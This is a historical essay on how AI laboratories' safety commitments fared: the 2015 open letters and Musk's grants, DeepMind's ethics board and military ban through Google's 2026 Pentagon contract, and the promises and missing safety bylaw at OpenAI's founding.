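The public result was the open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on 11 January, including the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious and half a dozen other Google staff. Leaders of laboratories that had sent nobody to Puerto Rico signed too: LeCun of Facebook, Guruduth Banavar of IBM, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, and Horvitz and Christopher Bishop of Microsoft. So did Hinton and Bengio. The page for *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* now shows 11,251 signatures. The laboratory leaders signed as individuals, with their employers' names beside their own.

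It was an easy letter to sign. Its main recommendation was "expanded research" to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions "pitfalls", but never uses the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence". The attached agenda was more specific. On the technical side, besides the problem of controlling a running system, it set out three kinds of work:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
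- Validity means making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not still behave badly.
- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.

The agenda also covered unemployment, legal liability, privacy and weapons. It discussed an intelligence explosion but quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who were sceptical of the idea. LeCun and Bostrom could therefore both sign without agreeing on much.

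GiveWell was unsure how many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. Its staff reasoned that if signatories did think so, that was evidence that the problem was serious. If they had signed without considering it, the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so, which was another reason to prepare. On this reasoning, almost any explanation for a signature would have supported more work on the risk. But experts' inattention is only a reason for somebody to investigate, and is not evidence that the danger is real.

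The letter did not commit any laboratory to specific action. None of its signatories promised to spend money, delay a project or let anyone inspect their work.

### Where Musk's $10 million went

Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on 15 January 2015, four days after the letter came out. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would pay for technical work, and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. Nearly 300 teams applied for about $100 million in total, and the Future of Life Institute picked 37 of them that July.

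The first round of grants used only part of Musk's donation and also drew on money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's share of the round had a cap of $6 million, to be spread evenly at $2 million a year for three years. That schedule made it nearly impossible to spend all of it if any projects lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the reviewers could fund every proposal they thought among the strongest.

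The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* put the planned total at about $7 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the University of Oxford expected it to make FHI the world's largest institute working on responses to smarter-than-human AI. About $450,000 was for workshops, a conference and courses. Most of the rest was for research projects, many of them quite small:

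- Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Owain Evans at Oxford studied how a machine could infer what people want by watching what they do.
- Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State worked on systems that notice an unfamiliar situation, act cautiously and ask for help.
- Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions.
- Heather Roff studied how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control".
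- MIRI was due $250,000 over three years for its mathematical research.

These projects dealt with several of the harms that people called "safety", but few of them studied deep learning, the technique that the laboratories were using. Open Philanthropy noted this gap and suspected that the competition's rules were partly responsible. The organisers told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and they capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its own costs, at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. A group that could get money from Google may not have thought a $100,000 application was worth the trouble.

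The institute later gave the first round's total as $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, reported a second round of ten grants totalling $2 million, also from Musk's pledge. Excluding Open Philanthropy's contribution, the two rounds account for roughly $7.3 million of the $10 million Musk pledged.

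### Weapons, a partnership and 23 principles

The July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons made a clearer request than the January one. Hassabis, LeCun, Norvig and Horvitz signed it, again as individuals, but governments would have to impose the ban it called for.

Three years later the institute asked the laboratories themselves for a promise. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 244 organisations and 3,187 people pledged not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation. The pledge committed it to a limit on its own conduct, but named no one who could check compliance or punish a breach. In June 2018 Google made a separate promise, in its own AI principles, not to design AI for weapons. It removed that passage in February 2025, and no outsider had the power to stop it. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that accompanied the change.

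Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI themselves and announced it on 28 September 2016, with Horvitz and Suleyman as interim chairs. Apple joined in January 2017 and OpenAI a few months later. Unlike with the letters, the companies themselves signed up. They adopted eight "tenets", under which members would try to spread the benefits of AI widely, protect privacy, make systems reliable and understandable, and oppose uses that violated human rights or international conventions.

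Most of the tenets describe what members will "seek" or "strive" to do, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken one. The founders planned a board with equal numbers of company and outside members, which gave the outsiders some say over what the Partnership studied and published, but none over what Facebook or Google built. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in October 2020 because it had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes. That is one disappointed member's judgement, but Access Now had taken part for more than two years.

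The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) called a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference. Participants voted on proposed principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. Hassabis, LeCun and Sutskever signed the principles as individuals.

Two of the principles dealt with competition between laboratories. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The other was that superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation. These went well beyond the 2015 letter, which had not mentioned superintelligence. But the principles did not specify who would decide that a team had cut corners, or what its rivals should do about it. California's legislature endorsed the principles without opposition in 2018, in a resolution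 that placed no duties on any company.

### Did the signatures change anything?

The obvious complaint is that signing these documents did not require laboratories to change their work. A laboratory leader could sign every one and continue the same experiments, while gaining a reputation for responsibility that helped with recruits and regulators. It is hard to point to a project that a laboratory cancelled or delayed because of any of these documents.

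Defenders reply that the letters were meant to make the subject respectable. Researchers in 2014 risked looking foolish if they talked about machines escaping human control, and GiveWell found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the question little attention before the January letter. Once Norvig, Hinton and the president of the main American AI society had signed, a graduate student could more easily raise it with a supervisor. The signatures also seem to have encouraged Musk's donation, which he explained by pointing to "all these leading AI researchers" who thought AI safety important.

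Musk's explanation is only partly convincing. He was already an adviser to CSER, had been warning about AI for months and had spoken at the conference, so he might well have given the money anyway. The growth of the field is also ambiguous evidence. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that MIRI and FHI did almost all AI safety work in 2014, while more than 50 organisations had programmes by 2016. Many of the newcomers had received one of the 37 grants, as one would expect if money, rather than respectability, brought researchers in. AlphaGo and the other successes of deep learning must also have persuaded some people that the subject mattered.

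There is better evidence that the institutes influenced the laboratories through people. MIRI reported closer relationships in 2015 with DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, Vicarious and GoodAI. Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who had both been in Puerto Rico, co-wrote a paper on how operators could interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, joined DeepMind in 2016, and Paul Christiano, one of the grant recipients, went to OpenAI. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* mentions several other key researchers who moved from the institutes and universities to these two laboratories. These researchers could have more effect there than a signature could, but each move also took someone from the small group who could criticise the laboratories from outside.

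### The institutes by 2026

In 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from raising money and hiring, and the university closed it in April 2024. CSER became part of a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Partnership on AI kept publishing voluntary guidance, including a 2023 framework for companies that release large AI models.

MIRI has largely given up on the research it did in 2015. MIRI (2025) describes a turn from technical work to warning the public and drafting an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, more than four times what it raised in 2015. Its first fundraiser in six years brought in just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching money on offer, but still fell well short of its $6 million target. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a bestselling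 book in 2025 arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die.

The Future of Life Institute now has more than 35 full-time staff, according to the current version of Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*. It also asks for far more than it did in Puerto Rico. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed, including Hinton and Bengio, who also signed in 2015. Hassabis has not signed.

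## What did DeepMind ask of Google in the name of safety, and what did it get?

DeepMind's reputation as a responsible laboratory rested largely on the terms of its sale to Google in January 2014. Its founders asked for a ban on military use and a review board with outside members to oversee their most powerful technology. Google agreed to both. By 2021 the plan was for a board of mostly senior Google executives to review DeepMind's work. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks.

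### What the founders feared

Shane Legg had said more in public about the danger of AI than his co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He lectured on it in 2009, the year before the three started the company. In 2011 he answered written questions from Alexander Kruel, a contributor to a discussion site, for a series described in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He also said that humans would probably go extinct eventually, and that technology would probably play a part.

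Reporters found Legg's remark about human extinction when Google bought DeepMind. An article quoted in *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider* interpreted it to mean that his own team's advances could wipe out humanity. But Legg gave no date and named no particular technology. His ranking of AI as the century's top risk is better evidence of what he believed, and it is striking because he was trying to build AI himself.

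Legg also expected human-level AI fairly soon. In the 2011 interview he put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at 50%, according to a profile in TIME, and at the end of that year he gave 2025 as the most likely date. He told the magazine that he often brought up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, since many found the subject "completely bonkers". When he was helping to sell DeepMind in 2013, his 2028 forecast implied an even chance that somebody would build dangerous AI within about 15 years, so who would control it was a practical question for him.

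Hassabis saw the danger partly as a problem of rivalry. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) history of DeepMind, describes him imagining a single team of elite scientists working on a safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre. A lone project would not have to cut corners to stay ahead of competitors, but it would concentrate a great deal of power, so somebody would have to oversee it.

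Mallaby's book is the fullest account of DeepMind's dealings with Google. He talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours. He also drew on Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis, and on rivals such as Ilya Sutskever. Much of the story still depends on what the participants remembered and chose to say years later.

### The bargain of 2013

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised only £2 million at first, £1.4 million of it from Peter Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get into the 2010 Singularity Summit, Hodson writes, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. By late 2012 Thiel thought the company was too expensive to invest more in. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising, and Google could pay for both researchers and computers. He spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google.

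According to an excerpt from Mallaby, Hassabis insisted on running DeepMind his own way, with its own culture and hiring methods, and on staying in London. He and Suleyman also demanded a ban on military uses of the technology and an ethics and safety review board that would include DeepMind's founders and several prominent outsiders. The board was meant to dilute Google's control over what DeepMind built.

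Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, found these terms hard to sell to its directors, who were being asked to pay a high price for a company and accept a structure that weakened their control over it. As a lawyer, he was unsure whether a company could sign a contract that stopped it from pursuing its shareholders' best interests, and he worried that shareholders would sue. Google's leaders were willing to think about AI safety, but preferred to do so without direction from outsiders.

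Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, shared Harrison's doubts at first but later sided with Hassabis. Harrison said Google could accept the founder or chief executive leaving in as many as half of its acquisitions. This time it wanted Hassabis as well as the company, and it would never have agreed to the structure if it had not seen him as the future of its AI strategy. Google's leaders therefore seem to have accepted the safety terms to get Hassabis, rather than because they thought outside oversight was a good idea, so the terms would last only as long as he had the bargaining power to keep them.

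Facebook had offered more money. Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg and turned him down because Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. According to press reports, however, Facebook broke off the talks. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, gave a different reason for the choice of Google in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* He understood that Google's bid was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its work, but he said he had no inside knowledge of the negotiations. Google's computing power was another attraction, perhaps the main one.

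These reasons are compatible, and it is impossible to say how much the board mattered. But the founders asked in private for something that made the sale harder, which is better evidence of sincerity than an interview or an open letter. Asking for it was not a great personal sacrifice, since Hassabis made about $136 million from the sale, Suleyman $34 million and Legg $29 million.

Reports of the total price vary. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* gives about $500 million, Hodson $600 million, The Guardian £400 million and Mallaby $650 million. The last two figures are nearly equal, because £400 million was then worth about $660 million.

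### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

At the time of the sale, outsiders knew only that Google had reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board. The news came from a leak to The Information, a technology news site, and neither company confirmed it when announcing the deal. Popular Science remarked that it was unclear how the board would work, who would be on it or when anyone would consult it.

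Five years later Hodson reported, citing a person familiar with the transaction, that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the acquisition, and that senior barristers in London had drafted it. The contract would prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and would give the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. The same source insisted that the agreement was more than cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board.

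Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously because their employers had not authorised them to talk. Hassabis refused to be interviewed. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. It is fairly certain that some such agreement existed, since Harrison's later account of the negotiation fits it well. The claim that it was legally strong is much less certain, because it comes from one unnamed person who may well have wanted the agreement to look strong, and nobody has published the text.

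Even if the description is accurate, the agreement had obvious weaknesses. It took effect only once DeepMind had built AGI, which left room for a dispute over whether it had. Google might have argued that a very capable and profitable system was still not AGI, while DeepMind would have had an incentive to argue that it was. As Hodson describes it, the agreement also gave the board no power over the many commercially useful systems that DeepMind might produce before then.

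The agreement was also difficult to enforce. Independent companies can enforce a contract by suing each other, but Google owned DeepMind after January 2014 and so had considerable influence over whether DeepMind would sue. The founders might have had rights of their own under the agreement, but they were also Google employees who were still due large sums from the sale. Hodson heard that Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015, had delayed those payments by two years.

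The agreement was also narrower than the word "ethics" suggests. With three founders on the board, it protected DeepMind from Google much more than it protected anyone else from DeepMind. If DeepMind's own researchers made a mistake, the only check would be the board's outside members, whose effectiveness would depend heavily on how much they were told.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board's one known early meeting took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard about DeepMind's plans.

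Musk was a strange choice for the role. Early in 2014 he had tried to buy DeepMind to keep it out of Google's hands, and a year later he was still bitter that he had failed. By June 2015, two months before the meeting to oversee DeepMind, he was also talking with Sam Altman about what became OpenAI, which Hoffman would later back.

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was furious. He had invited the two men in good faith, and they had used what they heard about his plans to "double-cross him". Whatever part the meeting played in OpenAI's founding, the board could not continue in that form, because an overseer needs to see confidential plans and no company will show them to people who are funding a competitor.

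Musk's behaviour was only part of the problem. DeepMind wanted outsiders who understood AI and were important enough to stand up to Google. Few such people existed in 2015, and most of them had money or ambitions in the field. Judges, medical ethicists or retired officials would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but they would have known little about neural networks and had to learn from the people they were overseeing.

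The meeting also damaged Hassabis's larger plan for a single careful project to build AGI, which was possible only while no other well-funded group was trying to build it. The people he had asked to help keep DeepMind safe had now set up a rival, which made a race likely.

### "Progressing very well"

DeepMind continued to cite the board publicly as a sign of its seriousness. In the year of the sale, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* repeated the news from a magazine profile of Hassabis. The board also featured in a BBC television item in October 2014, apparently Hassabis's first official interview since the acquisition. According to *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*, a guest's transcript of the programme, the item also reported that Google had agreed not to give DeepMind's software to the American military.

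The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who was on the board. By early 2017 it had received one answer on the record, from Hassabis at the January 2016 press conference about AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He said it was an internal board that discussed confidential matters, and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. He added that nothing major had happened that would warrant an announcement.

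He said this five months after the SpaceX meeting and one month after OpenAI's launch. It may have been literally true, if DeepMind had started again with new members. But two of the people at the only known meeting had just helped found a competitor, and "progressing very well" gave listeners no hint that anything had gone wrong.

A year later a DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, with long experience of ethical questions in other sciences, and that getting them up to speed took a lot of time. Bringing in such experts would have been a sensible response to the failure at SpaceX, though the spokesperson did not present it as one. The spokesperson's account was also hard to reconcile with Hassabis's description of an internal board, and with the role Hodson's source gave the board, since a board still learning the basics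 was not ready to take charge of AGI.

Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind. He thought getting the board right mattered more than acting quickly, because it was meant for long-term questions, and he could think of no other case in which a small group had persuaded a large company to accept such a mechanism. He had a point about the novelty, and AGI was not imminent in 2017. But his argument doesn't address the secrecy The Guardian was asking about. DeepMind could have published the members' names and the board's powers without revealing any research. Lucid.AI, a small company in Texas, had named the six members of its ethics board, and DeepMind itself had named the outside reviewers of its health division.

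Secrecy was bad for safety as well as for public relations. Outsiders who do not know who sits on a board cannot check its members for conflicts of interest, and they will not notice if it stops meeting. A member who resigns in protest has much less effect if no one knew he was a member.

### Trying to get out

DeepMind's founders soon began trying to replace the 2014 terms with a stronger arrangement, so they cannot have thought those terms were enough. The creation of Alphabet made Google one of several companies under a common parent, which made a more separate DeepMind easier to imagine.

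The founders proposed a board they called "3-3-3", with three seats for DeepMind, three for Google's side and three for independent outsiders. Either side would have needed support from the outsiders to outvote the other. The board would have governed the whole company, unlike the review board, whose reported power applied only to AGI. In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a short outline of a deal's main points that precedes the binding contract.

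Google then changed its mind. Page and Brin, who had overruled their own negotiator's doubts in 2014, were less involved in the company by then, and Hassabis had to deal with Sundar Pichai, Google's new chief executive. Pichai was more concerned with the near term, and there was a good deal of tension between the two men around 2017. A term sheet does not usually oblige anyone to complete the deal, so DeepMind could do little to hold Google to it. The original bargain was weak because it relied on the enthusiasm of Page and Brin, which Pichai did not share.

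The founders also had an outside offer from Hoffman, who, despite his part in OpenAI's launch, pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind become independent. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million, which implies costs of about £336 million. At that year's exchange rate, Hoffman's pledge would have covered these costs for a little over two years, if DeepMind earned nothing and its costs did not grow. An independent DeepMind would also have had to find computing power outside Google.

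DeepMind had some leverage because many of its researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and some would probably have left with him. Google therefore had strong reason to keep him content. It had much less reason to give up control, because Hassabis would stay without that if he was content.

Meanwhile, Google took over DeepMind's health team. Google announced its own health division in November 2018, and five days later DeepMind announced that the team would move there. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. It said that everyone had agreed the merger made sense, but the move angered members of the team, and people close to them told Hodson that more planned to leave. The review agreement, which focused on AGI, did not prevent the move.

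In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks were over. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders thought that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, and they had considered legal structures used by non-profits, among other ideas. Hassabis told staff on a video call that April that the talks had ended and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

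According to coverage quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, Google objected that a non-profit structure made no sense after all the money it had put in. This objection is close to what had worried Harrison in 2013, and it is not unreasonable. Alphabet's shareholders had paid for years of losses, and DeepMind was asking them to keep paying while giving up control of the result. But Google had known about the founders' views on control when it bought the company, and the founders had known that they were taking a corporation's money.

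Hassabis and Suleyman had wanted outsiders to dilute Google's control, but the new board had senior Google executives reviewing DeepMind. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Hassabis became head of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. He had more power inside Google than ever before, but DeepMind was no longer a separate organisation.

### Trust instead of contracts

Hassabis has since argued that he was wrong to want formal guarantees. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a passage from Mallaby's book in which he says he had been looking for a "trustless" arrangement, one that would keep AI safe without anybody having to rely on Google's goodwill. He came to think this was unrealistic, because a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch" and a charter written years in advance would probably draw its lines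 in the wrong places. He decided to work on winning Google's trust instead, so that he would be involved when a safety question came up.

This argument has some merit. The SpaceX meeting had shown how badly a board of distinguished outsiders could go wrong. Rules written in 2013 for a technology nobody had built might well have banned harmless things and missed dangerous ones. An executive who runs the laboratory can also stop a bad project quickly, whereas a review board may not hear of it until it is finished.

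Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026, thinks Hassabis has it backwards. An executive faces the same pressure as a board member would when a critical decision comes, and he also has shares in the company, friends among his colleagues and a self-image tied to his job. Outsiders also see less of what he decides. Turner points out that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Pichai had refused him the alternative. That is a reason to suspect that he was making the best of a defeat, though it does not make the philosophy false.

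The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when keeping a safety commitment means giving up something valuable. The ban on military use is the best test, because it was specific and did not depend on anyone declaring that AGI had arrived.

### What became of the military ban

Accounts of the ban's wording differ. The BBC item mentioned only the American military, but Hassabis's version is broader. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes him as saying that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". On that wording, even harmless office software for an army would break the promise if it used DeepMind's technology.

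No one has published the clause, so it is impossible to tell whether Google and DeepMind cancelled it, let it lapse in a restructuring or stopped observing it. The merger with Google Brain must have made the clause much harder to apply, because a joint team builds Gemini, Google's main AI model, and it is no longer clear which parts of the model came "out of DeepMind".

By April 2025 the ban was no longer in force. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), an interview for TIME, reported that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Perrigo reminded Hassabis of the 2014 contract and asked whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis did not dispute that the contract had existed. He said he did not think he had compromised, and that "we've updated things recently" because the world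 had become much more dangerous.

The February 2025 update to Google's AI principles dropped its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The post Hassabis co-wrote cited a global competition for leadership in AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that Google's values had not changed and that the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risks of harm.

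He gave Perrigo two main arguments. He said democracies faced serious threats and it was no longer safe to assume their values would win, so companies like Google ought to help their governments, particularly with cyber defence and protection against biological attacks. He also said freely downloadable models had become nearly as good as the best private ones. Anyone could use the downloadable models for anything, so a refusal by Google would achieve less than it once had.

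The first argument is serious, and many people who dislike war accept it. But it supports working with the military on some things, which Google could have done while keeping its ban on weapons. The second argument is weaker than it seems. If free models were an adequate substitute, the Pentagon would not have spent early 2026 pressing the leading American companies for unrestricted use of their models.

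The change in the principles was important. The old ones listed things that Google would not do, whereas under the new ones Google itself weighs benefits against harms each time. Turner objects that a principle is supposed to bind you in advance, so that you cannot talk yourself out of it when the benefits look large.

### The Pentagon contract

Google's military work then grew quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified service for its staff that runs on Gemini. On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement covering classified work. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), and Google described it as an amendment to an existing contract. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) says the deal allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for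 "any lawful government purpose", and that work on classified networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

Under the contract, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" are not intended uses of the AI, and the Pentagon "should not" use it for them. In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI points out that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Under another clause, Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

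Google conceded more to the government than at least one of its competitors did. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI said it had kept full control of its own. Anthropic had refused to sign without guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Google's leaders had good reason to fear the same treatment, which makes their decision easier to understand, but a promise is not worth much if it holds only until someone powerful objects.

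More than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, tried to stop the deal by signing a letter to Pichai on the day Google signed it. They argued that Google could not know how the Pentagon was using its models on classified work, and so could not prevent abuses. Turner had written a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they never gave him an assessment. Turner is a critic describing his own campaign, and he acknowledges that readers cannot check his account of private conversations.

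However, he also reports that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It did so after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. So Google's internal process can still stop a project that is obviously a weapon. This process will be much less useful under the April contract, because the Pentagon does not have to tell Google what it is using Gemini for.

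On the evidence so far, Hassabis's role in Google's decisions has not achieved what the ban was supposed to. He may have prevented something worse in private, though nobody outside could know. But the published terms contain no binding restriction on weapons, the one subject on which DeepMind had a written promise.

Several employees have left over the contract. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids and resigned in October 2026. She objected to Google's work for both the Israeli and American militaries, and no longer believed the company's technology would do more good than harm. Other DeepMind staff in Britain had voted to unionise in April 2026. According to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, they wanted a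 commitment not to develop technology whose main purpose is to hurt people, a right to refuse work on moral grounds, and an independent body to oversee ethics.

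## What did OpenAI promise at its founding, and what did its founders say in private?

OpenAI's founders shared the DeepMind founders' fear that one corporation, in their case Google, would control the most powerful AI. They set up a non-profit to compete with Google, whereas DeepMind's founders had bargained with it. Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it have since made many of the OpenAI founders' emails public, so anyone can compare what they promised in December 2015 with what they were telling each other at the time. The emails show real concern about safety, but they also contain a great deal about beating Google and hiring the right people. They include a plan for one specific safety rule, which does not appear in the bylaws OpenAI adopted.

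### What OpenAI promised in public

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 with a short statement by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Some of the statement's claims were much firmer than others.

| Subject | What OpenAI wrote | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | It was a non-profit, building "value for everyone rather than shareholders" | Anyone could check it, but OpenAI did not promise to stay a non-profit |
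| Purpose | To advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | OpenAI would be the judge of what that was |
| Distribution | AI should extend "individual human wills" and reach people broadly and evenly | A belief about AI in general, with no undertaking attached |
| Publication | Researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, posts or code | Encouragement only |
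| Patents | OpenAI would share its patents, "if any", with the world | A plain promise |
| Collaboration | It would work freely with other institutions, and with companies | A plain promise, but a vague one |
| Money | Its funders "have committed $1 billion" | A claim of fact, with no amount beside any funder's name |

OpenAI's firmest promise was about its patents, which Steven Levy's launch-day article described as royalty-free. AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes OpenAI telling the American tax authorities in 2016 that sharing research with the public was "central to the mission", though OpenAI also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. An owner can let everybody use a patent free of charge and still change the terms later.

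OpenAI devoted half a sentence of the statement to danger, writing that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers both accidents and misuse, but OpenAI did not propose any research on preventing either.

### Six months of emails

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that his firm, Y Combinator, start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

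Altman's argument depends on the unstated premise that one more competitor would not make the outcome worse. A new laboratory might hurry the others and leave everyone less time to be careful. If every group that distrusts the leader reasons as Altman did, they will end up in a race that none of them wanted. Perhaps he considered this and decided that Google was dangerous enough to justify the risk, but he did not discuss it in the email.

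In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled many dinners about AI that summer, including many with Musk, although only the one at the Rosewood hotel later became legendary.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan for building the first general AI. Spreading its power among individuals seemed safest to him, and he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement", meaning one that the design had to meet from the start. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it was unclear what that required, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

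Part of this plan was a real safety measure. The researchers would have a large financial upside, but it would come from Y Combinator's stock and would not depend on what they built, so they would have less reason to rush out a system. Altman had also proposed in private that five technology founders settle the difficult cases and have an "ongoing conversation" about what to make public. That is harder to reconcile with the public statement, in which AI belonged to everyone, and is similar to the small board that DeepMind wanted for its own AGI.

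Altman was also preparing a letter on regulation. He thought they should get the laboratory going first, then release the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. Musk replied to the email with "Agree on all".

By 20 November the plan was a Delaware non-profit with Musk, Altman and Sutskever as directors, who would elect two outsiders. Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied the same day that he wanted more independence from Y Combinator, disliked the mix of a non-profit salary and Y Combinator stock, and thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. He did not comment on the safety rule.

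### The missing bylaw

OpenAI's founding documents are public because it had to register as a charity in California. It attached them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the state's attorney general received that August. They are a certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and 11 pages of bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016.

The rule about dangerous technology is in neither document. The bylaws cover elections, committees, officers, conflicts of interest, insurance and grants, as any charity's might. California asked for the current bylaws, so the rule was apparently still missing about 20 months after the launch. The emails contain no explanation. The founders may have changed their minds, thought it was too early for such a rule because the laboratory had built nothing yet, or left the drafting to lawyers who started from a standard form.

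Despite the omission, the bylaws put all of OpenAI's activities under the board's ultimate direction, so the directors could have blocked a release if they had heard about it and wanted to. Under the planned rule, staff would have had to ask first, and releasing something dangerous without asking would have been a breach.

Even so, the rule's protection of the public would have depended on the board, which could have repealed it at any time. Under the bylaws, the directors are the corporation's only members, and only members can elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws. On the 2017 form, OpenAI listed Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also its president, as its three directors. Neither Sutskever nor the two outsiders were on the list.

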